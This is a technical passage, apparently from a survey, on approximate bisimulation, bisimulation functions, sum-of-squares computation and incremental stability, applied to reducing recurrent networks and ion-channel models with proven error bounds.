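- T₁ moves to a state with observation 1, and from there to either 2 or 4.
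- T₂ moves to one of two states that both have observation 1. One of them leads only to 2, and the other only to 4.
- T₃ moves to 1 and then to 3.

T₁ and T₃ are approximately bisimilar with precision 1. The relation pairs 0 with 0, 1 with 1, and both 2 and 4 with 3.

T₁ and T₂ produce the same two sequences, 0, 1, 2 and 0, 1, 4. The first move of T₂ determines whether it ends at 2 or 4, while T₁ can still reach either after its first move. If T₂ is in the state that leads to 2 and T₁ moves to 4, T₂ can only move to 2, so their values differ by 2.

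Girard and Pappas define a distance for each way of comparing two systems:

- The reachability distance compares only the sets of observations that the systems can reach.
- The language distance compares whole runs with the same labels, by their largest difference at any step.
- The simulation distance is the smallest precision with which one system approximately simulates the other.
- The bisimulation distance is the smallest precision with which the two are approximately bisimilar.

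(Strictly, the last two distances are the infima of the precisions that work.) For any two systems, each distance in this list is at most as large as the next.

| First and second system | Reachability | Language | Simulation of first by second | Bisimulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T₁ and T₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| T₁ and T₂ | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| x → −x from 1, and from −1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Safety depends only on which observations a system can reach, so the reachability distance, the smallest of the distances, would be enough. Girard and Pappas use the larger ones because the reachability distance cannot be computed exactly for most infinite systems. The language distance is also hard to compute because, as Girard explains in the 2013 slides, choosing the run that best matches a given run may require knowing the whole run. Simulation avoids this by choosing the match one move at a time.

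### What the relation says about a deterministic network

For two deterministic systems, the language, simulation and bisimulation distances are equal, just as the exact relations coincide. This applies to a network run from one given state and a reduced model with a single map and one initial state.

For such a pair, approximate bisimilarity means that the two outputs stay within ε of each other under every input sequence. It doesn't show that the two systems work the same way internally. The relation is still useful for proofs, because checking a condition on one step is enough to prove a claim about infinitely many steps.

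Branching matters again when the reduced model permits several next states, for example to account for its own error. Suppose that on "wait" the model can move to either of two states, one that responds correctly only to a left pulse and one that responds correctly only to a right pulse. Every complete run of the network has a matching run in the model. But simulation requires choosing the model's state before the pulse arrives, so the simulation distance can be large even though the language distance is zero.

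Bisimulation also requires the network to match every move the model can make, which is rarely possible when the model is nondeterministic. If the model permits two next observations that are 0.2 apart, the network's single next observation is at least 0.1 from one of them, so the precision of a bisimulation cannot be smaller than 0.1, however accurate the middle of the model's range is. A simulation of the network by the model has no such lower bound, because the model needs only one move that comes close to the network's.

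### Adding up a chain of reductions

Researchers often reduce a network in stages, for example by projecting it to fewer dimensions and then replacing its activation functions with linear pieces. If T₂ approximately simulates T₁ with precision ε₁, and T₃ approximately simulates T₂ with precision ε₂, then T₃ approximately simulates T₁ with precision ε₁ + ε₂. The proof composes the two relations, pairing a state of T₁ with a state of T₃ whenever some state of T₂ is paired with both. The same rule holds for approximate bisimulation.

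The precisions of successive stages add, so three stages with precisions 0.05, 0.02 and 0.1 give a total of 0.17. An exact stage, such as the reduction of a low-rank network, adds nothing. The sum is a worst case, since errors from different stages may partly cancel, but a proof must use it unless further analysis gives a tighter bound. All stages must use the same observation, and all simulations must run in the same direction.

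*Approximate equivalence and synchronization of metric transition systems* (Julius, D'Innocenzo and colleagues, 2009) extends the rule to labels. It defines a distance between labels and lets one system match a move with a slightly different label. The label tolerances add along a chain, as the observation precisions do. If the labels are elapsed times, one system may run a little early or late. With unlimited timing tolerance, approximate simulation requires only that each observation the first system can reach is close to one the second can reach. This is enough to carry over safety properties, but not statements about deadlines.

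### Safety and the direction of simulation

If a model approximately simulates a network with precision ε, every observation that the network can reach lies within ε of one that the model can reach. Girard and colleagues use this to check safety by enlarging the unsafe set by ε on all sides and testing the model against the enlarged set. If the model never enters the enlarged set, the network never enters the original one.

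Suppose Unit A and its linearization start between 0.5 and 1, and x < −0.3 is unsafe. With the precision of 0.24 found above, the enlarged unsafe set is x < −0.06. The linearization halves its state at each step, so it stays positive and never enters this set, which proves Unit A safe. If x < −0.2 is unsafe instead, the enlarged set is x < 0.04. The linearization enters this set as it decays towards 0, so the check is inconclusive, even though Unit A never becomes negative. The sharper precision of 0.119 would prove Unit A safe here too, because it enlarges the unsafe set only to x < −0.08.

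If the approximation is too loose, it may fail to prove that a safe system is safe. The wider the system's safety margin, the cruder the model can be, which Girard and Pappas summarize as "robustness simplifies verification". In their test on a 100-dimensional linear system, a six-dimensional model was too coarse to prove safety, but a ten-dimensional one succeeded.

As with exact simulation, the model must simulate the network, because the rule starts from a run of the network and finds a nearby run of the model. Proving that a network is unsafe requires the network to simulate the model, because that argument starts from an unsafe run of the model. The model must also reach a point more than ε inside the unsafe set, so that every observation within ε of that point is unsafe. Approximate bisimulation supports both arguments, but the check is inconclusive if the model comes within ε of the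 unsafe set without going more than ε inside it. If both systems are deterministic and accept every input, simulation in one direction implies simulation in the other, because the distance between two runs is symmetric.

The direction also depends on whether the question is about all runs or about the existence of one. In *Approximate Simulation-Based Verification of Compatibility of the Friedkin-Johnsen Model with Binary Observations*, Xing, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model of opinion formation could have produced a recorded series of yes-or-no answers. They build a finite set of simplified models that approximately simulates every original model in a given range. If no simplified model fits the record within the tolerance, no original model fits it. If a simplified model does fit, an original model might too, but this isn't certain.

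### Properties with order and timing

Many requirements do more than forbid an event, such as "the output reaches 0.7 within three steps and stays there". Temporal logic expresses such requirements with operators like "always" and "eventually". A formula is ordinarily either true or false of a run, which doesn't show how close the run came to failing. *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) therefore assigns each formula a number calculated from its parts.

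| Formula | Value at step t |
|---|---|
| The output is in the set S | Distance from the output to the boundary of S, positive inside S and negative outside |
| Not φ | Minus the value of φ |
| φ and ψ | The smaller of the two values |
| φ or ψ | The larger of the two values |
| Always φ | The smallest value of φ from step t onwards |
| Eventually φ | The largest value of φ from step t onwards |

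When "eventually" has a deadline, it takes the largest value only over the steps up to that deadline. Fainekos and Pappas prove that if a formula has a positive value r on a run, every run that stays less than r away from that run also satisfies the formula, so r is a robustness margin.

Combining this with approximate simulation gives a transfer rule. If the model approximately simulates the network with precision ε, and every run of the model satisfies a formula with a margin above ε, then every run of the network satisfies it too. *MTL Robust Testing and Verification for LPV Systems* (Fainekos and Pappas) similarly combines approximate bisimulation and robustness margins to verify linear systems with uncertain parameters.

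For example, the rule applies to Unit B started at 0.2 and the three-piece model that doubles values up to 0.5 and maps larger ones to 1.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit B | 0.2 | 0.380 | 0.641 | 0.857 | 0.937 | 0.954 |
| Difference | 0 | 0.020 | 0.159 | 0.143 | 0.063 | 0.046 |

After step 3, the model stays at 1 and the unit climbs towards 0.9575, so the difference keeps shrinking. Both systems are deterministic and each has one initial state, so the precision is the largest difference at any step, about 0.16.

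The requirement is that the output reaches 0.7 within three steps and stays at or above it. In the model, the formula "always at least 0.7" has the value −0.5 from step 0, −0.3 from step 1, 0.1 from step 2 and 0.3 from step 3. The largest of these is 0.3, which exceeds the precision of 0.16, so Unit B meets the requirement. With a deadline of two steps, the model still satisfies the formula, but with a margin of 0.1. This is below the precision, so the model's result doesn't show whether Unit B meets the deadline. Unit B misses it, because its output is only 0.641 after two steps.

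The calculated margin can be smaller than the true one, but never larger. In an example by Fainekos and Pappas, a signal stays at 0, and the formula requires it to be in (−1, 2) or (−2, 1) at every moment. The signal could move by almost 2 in either direction without breaking the formula, but the calculation gives 1 because it measures the distance to the edge of each interval separately. If the two intervals are instead [0, ∞) and (−∞, 0], no signal can break the formula, yet the calculated margin is 0. For satisfied formulas built only from "and" and "always", the calculated margin is exact.

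One can also make the formula stricter before checking the model. In *Temporal Logic Motion Planning for Dynamic Robots*, Fainekos, Girard and colleagues do this for a robot controlled through forces, and plan its path with a simpler model that sets the velocity directly. If the robot can accelerate strongly enough, it can follow every path of the model to within a distance equal to twice the model's top speed, in their units. They derive a formula strict enough that any path within that distance of a path satisfying it meets the original requirement. In their example, the robot must visit three other regions in order, then return to its starting region and stay there, avoiding the first two regions on the way back. Here the robot must simulate the model, because the planner chooses a path for the model and the robot has to follow it.

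### What closeness does not preserve

A property with no margin doesn't carry over, however small ε is. In the example above, the model reaches exactly 1 and stays there, but Unit B never does. If a model converges to a point p, this guarantees only that the network's output eventually stays within any given distance of p larger than ε. Fainekos and Pappas also warn that their formulas do not capture limits. A signal that decays exponentially towards 0 gets arbitrarily close to it but never satisfies "eventually at most 0".

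Claims about mechanism can fail in the same way. Suppose a network with the update x → −x starts at 0.01, and its reduced model, with the update z → z, starts at 0. The two are approximately bisimilar with precision 0.01, but the model stays at 0 while the network alternates between 0.01 and −0.01. So a network whose outputs stay close to those of its reduced model may not have the model's fixed points, or the same eigenvalues at them.

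### Choosing what to observe

The precision depends on the observation, and only properties of what is observed can transfer. In the robot example, Fainekos and colleagues observe the position but not the velocity, so their precision supports conclusions about where the robot goes but not about how fast it moves.

For a recurrent network, the main choice is whether to observe the readout or the full hidden state. Close hidden states give close linear readouts. If the readout is the average of 100 units, hidden states at most 0.5 apart give readouts at most 0.05 apart. However, hidden states can be far apart even when their readouts are equal. If the readout is the sum of two units, the states (0.9, −0.9) and (0, 0) both give 0, although they are 1.27 apart. Observing only the readout therefore usually allows a smaller ε, and it is enough for showing that a motor command stays within a limit.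 A claim about activity inside the network requires an observation that includes that activity.

Observing the full state also limits how far one can reduce a network. A two-dimensional model then needs a map from its state to the network's state, and if that map is linear, its outputs all lie in a plane. If the network reaches a state 0.3 away from that plane, ε is at least 0.3, however well the model reproduces the motion within the plane. The same model might be exact if the observation is the readout instead.

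Readouts that report a decision cause a different problem, because close values can produce different reports. The agents studied by Xing and colleagues report 1 if their opinion is at or above a threshold and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of 0.5, opinions of 0.499 and 0.501 give different reports, while opinions of 0.51 and 0.99 give the same one. Xing and colleagues therefore require both the opinions and the reports to be close. If the network computes its decision from a continuous readout, one can also observe that readout and require it to stay more than ε from the threshold.

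A similar difficulty arises when the observation includes which linear piece is active. Girard and colleagues study hybrid systems, which switch between several laws of motion. They include the current law in the observation and set the distance between different laws to infinity, so two systems related with finite precision must switch at the same moment.

Requiring the pieces to match is a strong condition for a piecewise-linear model. From a start at 0.252, the three-piece model of Unit B moves to 0.504, crossing the boundary between two pieces at 0.5, while the unit moves only to 0.465. The precision from this start is therefore infinite if the observation includes the piece, and 0.27 if it includes only the value.

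### Networks connected to other systems

Girard and Pappas also prove that if two systems run side by side with the same labels, replacing each with an approximation gives a combined system close to the original one. When the distance between two combined observations is the sum of the separate distances, as Julius and colleagues define it, the precision of the combined approximation is the sum of the two separate precisions.

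The theorem covers the language, simulation and bisimulation distances, but not the reachability distance, which does not depend on when each state is reached. For example, if one copy of the map x → −x starts at 1 and another starts at −1, both have the reachable set {1, −1}, but their states differ at every step.

When a network controls a machine, its output affects its later inputs. If a slightly different model replaces the network, the machine moves slightly differently and sends back different inputs. The definitions don't cover this case because they compare the network and the model only under equal inputs.

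Girard (2007), in *A Composition Theorem for Bisimulation Functions*, deals with feedback by bounding how strongly a system reacts to a difference in its input. For a suitable continuous-time system, with positive constants λ and γ, two runs x and x′ under inputs u and u′ satisfy

‖x(t) − x′(t)‖ ≤ e^(−λt)·V₀ + (γ/λ)·(largest difference between u and u′),

where V₀ depends on the two starts. The effect of the starts fades, and the ratio γ/λ, called the gain, limits the lasting effect of the inputs. When two systems feed each other, a difference passes through both gains on its way round the loop. Girard proves that the connected system has a bound of the same form if the product of the two gains is below 1. This is the small-gain condition.

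*Compositional Construction of Approximate Abstractions of Interconnected Control Systems* (2015) applies the idea to any number of subsystems, each with its own approximation. The product of the gains around each cycle of connections must be less than 1, so that the cycle does not amplify the mismatch between outputs. *Towards composition of conformant systems* (2015) gives a related condition for hybrid systems that also depends on how much the connection restricts the inputs each system can receive.

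An example in discrete time shows what goes wrong without the condition. Let the machine be x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t), so that a lasting difference d in its input produces a difference of up to 2d in its state. The controller has no memory and outputs u = kx, while its model outputs kx + 0.01, so their outputs always differ by 0.01 when their inputs are equal. Both loops start at x = 0.

| k | Product of the gains | Difference between the two loops |
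|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | Approaches 0.033 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 11.6 after 50 steps, and still growing |
| −0.6 | 1.2 | Never more than 0.01 |

The last row shows that the condition is sufficient but not necessary. It uses only the sizes of the gains, so it doesn't account for feedback that opposes an error. In such a case, one can treat the controller and the machine as a single transition system and relate it directly to the system formed by the model and the machine. The original definitions then apply without a gain condition, but the relation must also cover the machine's state, and the result holds only for that machine.

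## Bisimulation functions and how they are computed

The relation used for Unit A, which contained all pairs of states at most ε apart, was a guess. For larger systems, researchers instead look for a bisimulation function, a formula that gives every pair of states a number that need never rise as both systems move. Software can often find such a formula.

### Definition and precision

Let x be a state of the network and y a state of the reduced model. A function V(x, y), with values of zero or more, is a bisimulation function if every pair meets three conditions:

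1. V(x, y) is at least the distance between the observations of x and y.
2. For every move of the network from x to some x′, the model has a move with the same label from y to some y′ such that V(x′, y′) ≤ V(x, y).
3. For every move of the model from y to some y′, the network has a move with the same label from x to some x′ such that V(x′, y′) ≤ V(x, y).

If V meets only conditions 1 and 2, it is a simulation function of the network by the model.

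For any ε, the relation R containing every pair (x, y) with V(x, y) ≤ ε is an ε-approximate bisimulation. By condition 1, the observations of any pair in R are at most ε apart. If the network moves from x to x′, then by condition 2, the model can move from y to some y′ with V(x′, y′) ≤ V(x, y) ≤ ε, so the new pair is also in R. Condition 3 gives the same result for the model's moves.

The starting states determine how large ε has to be. For each start x₀ of the network, pick the model's start y₀ that makes V(x₀, y₀) smallest, and note the worst value over all x₀. Then do the same from the model's side. The larger of the two results is the precision:

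ε = max( max over x₀ of min over y₀ of V(x₀, y₀), max over y₀ of min over x₀ of V(x₀, y₀) ).

For Unit A and its linearization z → 0.5z, with states between −1 and 1, V(x, z) = max(|x − z|, 0.24) is a bisimulation function. By the earlier calculation, one update turns a distance d into at most 0.12 + 0.5d, which never exceeds the larger of d and 0.24. If both systems can start anywhere in the range, ε is 0.24, as before. If the model can start only between −0.5 and 0.5, the closest it can start to a network state of 1 is 0.5, so ε rises to 0.5.

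Many functions can meet the conditions for the same two systems, and smaller ones give better precision. Girard and Pappas construct the smallest one in rounds, starting from the distance between observations. In each round, they raise a pair's value, if necessary, to that of the pair reached when one system makes the worst possible move and the other makes its best reply. In the earlier example with T₁ and T₂, the starting pair initially has the value 0. After one round, every pair in which both systems show 1 has the value 2, because T₁ can still move to whichever of 2 and 4 T₂ cannot reach. The next round raises the starting pair's value to 2, which is the bisimulation distance.

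The rounds of computation end for finite systems but may continue forever when there are infinitely many states, so practical methods accept any function that meets the conditions for a bisimulation function. The resulting precision is an upper bound on the true distance and can be much larger than it.

### Comparison with Lyapunov functions

Engineers use a Lyapunov function to prove that a system stays near a resting state. The function is zero at the resting state, positive elsewhere, and never increases along a trajectory, so if its value starts below some level, it stays below that level. A bisimulation function applies the same idea to a pair of systems treated as one, but it bounds the difference between their outputs instead of the distance to a resting state.

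Suppose the network follows dx/dt = f(x) and the model follows dy/dt = g(y). Conditions 2 and 3 then hold if

∂V/∂x · f(x) + ∂V/∂y · g(y) ≤ 0

for all x and y. The left side is the rate of change of V. It contains only known functions, so nobody has to solve for a trajectory.

The comparison is less exact for systems with disturbances. A robust control Lyapunov function requires a single choice of control that works against every disturbance. Girard and colleagues point out that the condition for a simulation function is weaker, because the simulating system's response can depend on the other system's move.

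Girard also uses a stronger condition, for two runs of one system under inputs u and u′:

dV/dt ≤ −λV + γ‖u − u′‖.

If the inputs never differ by more than D, V falls whenever it is above γD/λ, which gives the gain γ/λ in the earlier bound. Incrementally stable systems, whose trajectories converge to each other under equal inputs, are a natural source of such functions.

The same condition explains the small-gain rule for two systems that each take the other's output as input. Girard combines their bisimulation functions V₁ and V₂ into α₁V₁ + α₂V₂, with positive weights. Each system's own decay contributes −α₁λ₁V₁ and −α₂λ₂V₂ to the rate of change, while the connection adds at most α₂γ₂V₁ and α₁γ₁V₂. The sum decays if α₁λ₁ > α₂γ₂ and α₂λ₂ > α₁γ₁. Weights that satisfy both inequalities exist exactly when γ₁γ₂ < λ₁λ₂.

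### Linear systems

Girard and Pappas, in *Approximate Bisimulations for Constrained Linear Systems*, turn the search for V into matrix algebra. Let the two systems be dx/dt = A₁x and dy/dt = A₂y, with outputs C₁x and C₂y. Stack the states into one vector s, put A₁ and A₂ on the diagonal of a larger matrix A, and set C = [C₁ −C₂], so that Cs is the difference between the outputs. For V(s) = √(sᵀPs), with P a symmetric matrix, the conditions become

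P − CᵀC ≥ 0 and AᵀP + PA ≤ 0,

where "≥ 0" means that a matrix has no negative eigenvalues and "≤ 0" that it has no positive ones. Semidefinite programming, a standard type of convex optimization, finds such a P efficiently. In discrete time the second condition is AᵀPA − P ≤ 0.

When both systems are stable, a solution of the form P = CᵀC + N always exists. It can be found by choosing a matrix Q ≥ 0 for which Q − (AᵀCᵀC + CᵀCA) ≥ 0 and solving the Lyapunov equation AᵀN + NA = −Q for N. Any two stable linear systems with bounded sets of initial states are therefore approximately bisimilar with some finite precision, so the term "approximately bisimilar" means very little unless the precision is given.

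A small calculation shows what a solution looks like. Let the network be dx/dt = −x and the model dy/dt = −2y, let both start at 1, and observe both states. Take

V² = 1.03x² − 1.94xy + 1.03y².

Condition 1 holds because V² − (x − y)² = 0.03(x + y)², which is never negative. The rate of change of V² is −2.06x² + 5.82xy − 4.12y², or about −2.06(x − 1.4126y)² − 0.009y², which is never positive. The precision is V(1, 1) = √0.12, about 0.35. The true largest difference is 0.25, reached after about 0.69 time units. No quadratic V² gives a bound below 0.343 here, so most of the gap between the precision and the true difference comes from restricting V² to quadratics.

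Quadratic functions are too restrictive when disturbances act on the systems, because a quadratic V is 0 when both states are 0, yet a disturbance can then push one state away from the other. For bounded disturbances, Girard and Pappas use V(s) = max(α, √(sᵀPs)). The square root accounts for the difference due to the initial states, and the constant α accounts for the lasting difference due to disturbances. In their example, dx/dt = −x + u, with u anywhere between 0 and 1, and dy/dt = −y, which gives V = max(|x − y|, 1). The constant must be at least 1 because a steady u = 1 takes x to 1 while y goes to 0.

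### Keeping the unstable directions

Most pairs of unstable systems have no finite bisimulation function V. If dx/dt = x and dy/dt = 1.01y both start at 1, their difference grows without limit, although their rates differ by only one per cent. Girard and Pappas therefore split each system into an unstable part and a stable part. They require the unstable parts to match exactly, and set V to infinity for pairs of states whose unstable parts don't match. The stable parts may differ, and V bounds the effect of that difference.

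A system can therefore be reduced by keeping every unstable direction and dropping stable ones, starting with those that decay fastest. Girard and Pappas tested this method on a 100-dimensional system with six unstable dimensions and random dynamics in the other 94. One reduced model kept only the six unstable directions, and the other also kept the four stable directions that decay most slowly. The computation times were measured on a 700 MHz Pentium 3, and those for the reduced models include finding the bisimulation function and the precision.

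| System | Dimensions | Computing time | Outcome of the safety check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 51 seconds | Safe |
| Unstable directions only | 6 | Under 1 second | Inconclusive |
| Unstable and four slowest stable directions | 10 | About 4 seconds | Safe |

The smaller model's error bound was too wide. The same happened in a ten-dimensional example from the paper on constrained systems, where the four unstable directions were not enough to prove safety until two stable ones were added.

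This supports paying attention to the unstable directions of a trained network's saddles, such as the saddles Sussillo and Barak found between memories. But the theorem concerns linear systems, where a perturbation along a given direction grows or decays at the same rate everywhere, which isn't true of a recurrent network. *Approximate Reduction of Dynamical Systems* (Tabuada, Ames and colleagues, 2007) extends projection with hard error bounds to nonlinear systems, using conditions related to incremental stability.

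### Polynomial and switching systems

If f, g and the observations are polynomials, V² can be chosen as a polynomial p. Both p minus the squared difference between the outputs and the negative of p's rate of change must then be nonnegative everywhere. This is hard to check directly in general, so sum-of-squares programming uses a stronger condition that is easier to check. It requires each of these two polynomials to be a sum of squares of other polynomials. The two identities in the example with −x and −2y have this form. Semidefinite programming can search for the coefficients of p and the squares together.

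Some nonnegative polynomials aren't sums of squares, so a failed search doesn't show that the systems are far apart, or even that no polynomial V exists. The number of unknown coefficients also grows quickly with the number of variables and the degree.

Smith, Yin and Arcak (2019), in *Continuous Abstraction of Nonlinear Systems using Sum-of-Squares Programming*, compute a simulation function together with a controller that makes a complicated system follow a simple one. The optimizer can choose the controller to bring the two systems closer. A controller can't be added when the goal is to explain a trained network, because it would change the network.

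Piecewise-linear models need extra conditions because their law of motion changes at boundaries. For each law, Girard and colleagues use a simulation function V and a limit β on its value. If the original system can switch at some state, the model must be able to switch at every state that gives a V of at most β when paired with it. After the switch, V for the next law must not exceed that law's β. This last condition holds automatically if the state doesn't jump at boundaries, as in the continuous-time networks of Brändle and colleagues, and all the laws share one V and one β.

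The original system and its model may reach a boundary at different times. Widening the switching regions allows for this difference, but it also gives the model several possible next steps, so the result is usually a simulation rather than a bisimulation.

Girard and colleagues applied the method to a robot that switches between six velocity commands. Its continuous state has six dimensions, two each for position, velocity and the controller's memory. The reduced model keeps only the two for position, and a common simulation function gives a precision of 0.4. The reachability computation for the original system didn't terminate, and they stopped it after a set number of iterations. They computed the reduced model's reachable set exactly and used it to show that the robot always stays inside a ring around the origin.

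### Candidates checked by a solver

One can also separate finding V from proving that it works. Murthy, Islam and colleagues (2015), in *Computing bisimulation functions using SOS optimization and δ-decidability over the reals*, do this in a tool named BFComp. It first tries a sum-of-squares program that covers all inputs. If the error bound is too loose, the tool continues as follows:

1. It requires V to decay only at the points of a grid of inputs, which usually leaves more room for a tight bound.
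2. It passes the resulting candidate to dReal, a solver for formulas over real numbers, which looks for a state and input where V fails to decay.
3. If dReal finds one, the tool uses it to refine the grid and returns to the first step.
4. If dReal proves that there is none in the region considered, the candidate is a valid bisimulation function there.

The δ in the title is the solver's numerical tolerance and is unrelated to the precision ε. If the solver proves that no violation exists, that result is exact, but a violation it reports may fall within the tolerance and not be real.

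Any method could produce the candidate bisimulation function, including training a neural network to satisfy the conditions at sampled states. The solver would still have to check the states between the samples, which becomes computationally demanding as the number of state variables grows.

### Ion channels in a model heart cell

Biologists had the problem of a large model with simpler mechanisms inside it before anyone asked the question about trained networks in these terms.

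The Iyer–Mazhari–Winslow model of a heart muscle cell has 67 variables. Thirteen of them are the probabilities that a sodium channel is in each of 13 molecular states, with transition rates that depend on the cell's voltage. *Model-order reduction of ion channel dynamics using approximate bisimulation* (2015) replaces these 13 states with a two-variable model of the Hodgkin–Huxley type, the classical description of a channel by gates that open and close.

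The researchers fitted the gates' voltage-dependent parameters to more than 20,000 traces from the detailed channel models. They then proved a bound on the distance between the observations of each detailed model and its replacement, and ran the whole-cell model to see how sensitive it was to the change. They did the same for a ten-state potassium channel.

The proof for an isolated channel doesn't cover a channel inside a cell, where the channel's current changes the voltage, which in turn changes the channel. Islam, Murthy and colleagues, in *Compositionality results for cardiac cell dynamics*, use Girard's small-gain theorem to show that the two-variable sodium channel can safely replace the original inside the cell model. Murthy and colleagues used BFComp to reduce a different potassium channel from four variables to one. *Ion channel model reduction using manifold boundaries* cites the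 sodium and potassium reductions and notes that researchers have simplified whole-cell models more often than models of individual channels.

This is close to what a dynamical explanation of a network would need: a simple model fitted to traces, a proved bound, and an argument that the bound still holds under feedback. Ion channels are an easier case, though, because at a fixed voltage their state probabilities follow a linear equation and normally settle to the same values from any starting point. Recurrent networks are nonlinear and may have several resting states.

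### A direct application to recurrent networks

Donnarumma, Murano and Prevete (2015), in *Dynamic network functional comparison via approximate-bisimulation*, computed bisimulation functions for small recurrent networks in continuous time. Neuron i follows

τᵢ dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼσ(yⱼ + θⱼ) + Iᵢ,

where τᵢ is a time constant, θⱼ a bias, Iᵢ a constant input and σ(v) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ) the sigmoid function. Their procedure has four steps:

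1. Choose the neurons whose activity to compare.
2. Replace σ with a polynomial, since sum-of-squares programming can't handle the sigmoid itself. The states stay in a bounded range, where a polynomial of high enough order can come as close to σ as desired. They used order 8, fitted by least squares between −30 and 30, with a mean error of 0.063.
3. Write V² as a general quadratic polynomial in the states, and let the optimizer choose coefficients that satisfy the sum-of-squares conditions and keep V small.
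4. Take the largest value of V over the permitted starts as the bound.

In the main test, each network was a single neuron, dy/dt = −y + wσ(y), with one stable resting state. Donnarumma and colleagues compared the network with weight w = −15 to networks with five other weights, using initial states between −1 and 1.

| Weight of the second network | Bound from equal starts | Bound from unequal starts |
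|---|---|---|
| −16 | 0.20 | 2.73 |
| −17 | 0.32 | 3.14 |
| −18 | 0.58 | 3.44 |
| −19 | 0.75 | 3.53 |
| −20 | 0.92 | 3.63 |

The bounds grow with the difference between the weights. The column for unequal starts covers every combination of starts, including −1 with 1, which are 2 apart. Approximate bisimilarity is defined using only the best match to each start, so the column for equal starts is closer to the precision. In 500 simulated runs per comparison, all from equal starts, the original networks never differed by more than the bound.

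They also tested two pairs described as having three resting states, two stable and one unstable. The bound was 22.76 with I = −2.5 and weights of 6 and 7, and 32.26 with I = −5 and weights of 10 and 11. Finally, they compared fully connected networks of two and three neurons, with random weights between 0 and 1, against copies that received an extra constant input. Each entry below is the average bound over 30 sets of weights.

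| Extra input | Two neurons | Three neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 13 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 20 |
| 10 | 14.7 | 36 |

### Testing the bounds

The following checks are calculations from the published equations, not results of the study. When the one-neuron equations are solved numerically from a common start of 1, the solutions for weights −15 and −16 differ by at most about 0.065, and those for −15 and −20 by at most about 0.29. The computed bounds are roughly three times as large, so they are loose but still informative.

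However, these proofs cover only the polynomial networks. An ordinary least-squares fit of order 8 between −30 and 30 reproduces the reported mean error of 0.063, but the error is much larger where these neurons operate. The sigmoid network with weight −15 settles at −1.92, where σ is 0.13 and the polynomial is 0.34. The polynomial network settles at about −3.36. Replacing the sigmoid therefore moves the resting state by 1.44, which is more than any of the bounds for networks that start in the same state. Donnarumma and colleagues do not add this error to their bounds, and they leave a combined bound to future work. The original networks stayed within the bounds in their simulations, but this does not prove that they always will.

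The bounds of 22.76 and 32.26 are uninformative. A neuron with a positive weight w that starts between I and I + w stays there, because σ lies between 0 and 1. In the pair with I = −2.5, all states therefore lie between −2.5 and 4.5 and can't be more than 7 apart. In the pair with I = −5, they can't be more than 11 apart. These limits don't require a bisimulation function, and they are about a third of the computed bounds.

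Neither network in the pair with I = −2.5 has three resting states, because a sigmoid neuron with weight 6 has three only when I is between −3.42 and −2.58, and one with weight 7 only when I is between −4.22 and −2.78. Both networks in the pair with I = −5 do have three, but a better method couldn't have helped much there. When both start at −0.1, the neuron with weight 10 settles at −4.93 and the one with weight 11 at 5.97, because −0.1 is below the first neuron's separatrix and above the second's.

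The study also gives no bounds for a network and a smaller model of it. Its definitions allow networks of different sizes, but every test compares two networks of the same size. The tests also use only constant inputs. For a network with changing inputs, V must not increase under any input the network might receive.

In the three-neuron example with an extra input of 0.1, the average bound is 13, even though the states of both networks stay between 0 and 3.1 and so can't be more than 5.4 apart. The equations give a much smaller limit. The slope of σ is at most 1/4, and each neuron has three incoming weights of at most 1. If the largest difference between the networks in any neuron is d, the connections increase it at a rate of at most 0.75d, while the term −y reduces it at a rate of d. An input difference of 0.1 can therefore build up to at most 0.1/(1 − 0.75) = 0.4 in any neuron, which puts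 the networks at most 0.7 apart. This points to a better way of finding V. Donnarumma and colleagues suggest using matrix measures, which quantify this kind of convergence, to simplify the search.

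## Incremental stability and the error bound it gives

The limit for the three-neuron networks holds because the term −y shrinks a difference between the networks faster than the connections can enlarge it. A system is incrementally stable if all its trajectories converge to each other in this way. In such a system, a bound on the one-step error also limits the error at every later step. Unit B isn't incrementally stable, which is why a one-step error of 0.01 could grow to 1.9.

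### Convergence between trajectories

Angeli gave the standard definitions in 2002, and Pola, Girard and Tabuada (2007), in *Approximately Bisimilar Symbolic Models for Nonlinear Control Systems*, restate them. A system is incrementally globally asymptotically stable if any two of its trajectories under the same input satisfy

‖x(t) − x′(t)‖ ≤ β(‖x(0) − x′(0)‖, t).

The function β is zero when the starts coincide, grows with the distance between them, and falls to zero as t grows. Incremental input-to-state stability also allows the inputs u and u′ to differ:

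‖x(t) − x′(t)‖ ≤ β(‖x(0) − x′(0)‖, t) + γ(largest difference between u and u′),

where γ is zero at zero and increasing. With equal inputs the last term vanishes, so this property implies incremental global asymptotic stability.

Stability of a single equilibrium is weaker than incremental stability, because it compares trajectories only with one resting state under one fixed input. Suppose Unit B has an input u, so that its update is x → tanh(2x + u). When u is held at 1, every trajectory converges to a single resting state at about 0.995, so a test at that input would find a globally stable equilibrium. But the unit isn't incrementally stable, because when u is held at 0 it is the original Unit B, with two basins. Conversely, Pola and Tabuada (2007) note in *Symbolic Models for Nonlinear Control Systems* that if 0 is a resting state under zero input, incremental stability makes it globally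 stable, because one of the two trajectories being compared can be the one that stays at 0.

Checking these inequalities directly requires knowing every trajectory. Angeli proved that when the inputs come from a closed and bounded set, incremental global asymptotic stability is equivalent to the existence of a Lyapunov function for pairs of states. This is a smooth function V(x, x′) that lies between two increasing functions of the distance ‖x − x′‖ and strictly decreases along any two distinct trajectories under the same input. Once V is rescaled so that it is never smaller than the distance, it is a bisimulation function between the system and itself.

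Contraction is a simpler condition that is enough for incremental stability. An update F contracts at rate L < 1 if

‖F(h, u) − F(h′, u)‖ ≤ L‖h − h′‖

for all states h and h′ and all inputs u. Then β(r, t) = Lᵗr. Shakib uses a looser definition, with β(r, t) = τLᵗr for some constant τ, which lets the distance grow at first before it shrinks.

### From one-step error to a precision

Let the network have the update F and the reduced model the update M, both on the same state space. Let h and z be their current states and d(t) the distance between them. Adding and subtracting F(z, u) gives

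d(t+1) = ‖F(h, u) − M(z, u)‖ ≤ ‖F(h, u) − F(z, u)‖ + ‖F(z, u) − M(z, u)‖ ≤ L·d(t) + e.

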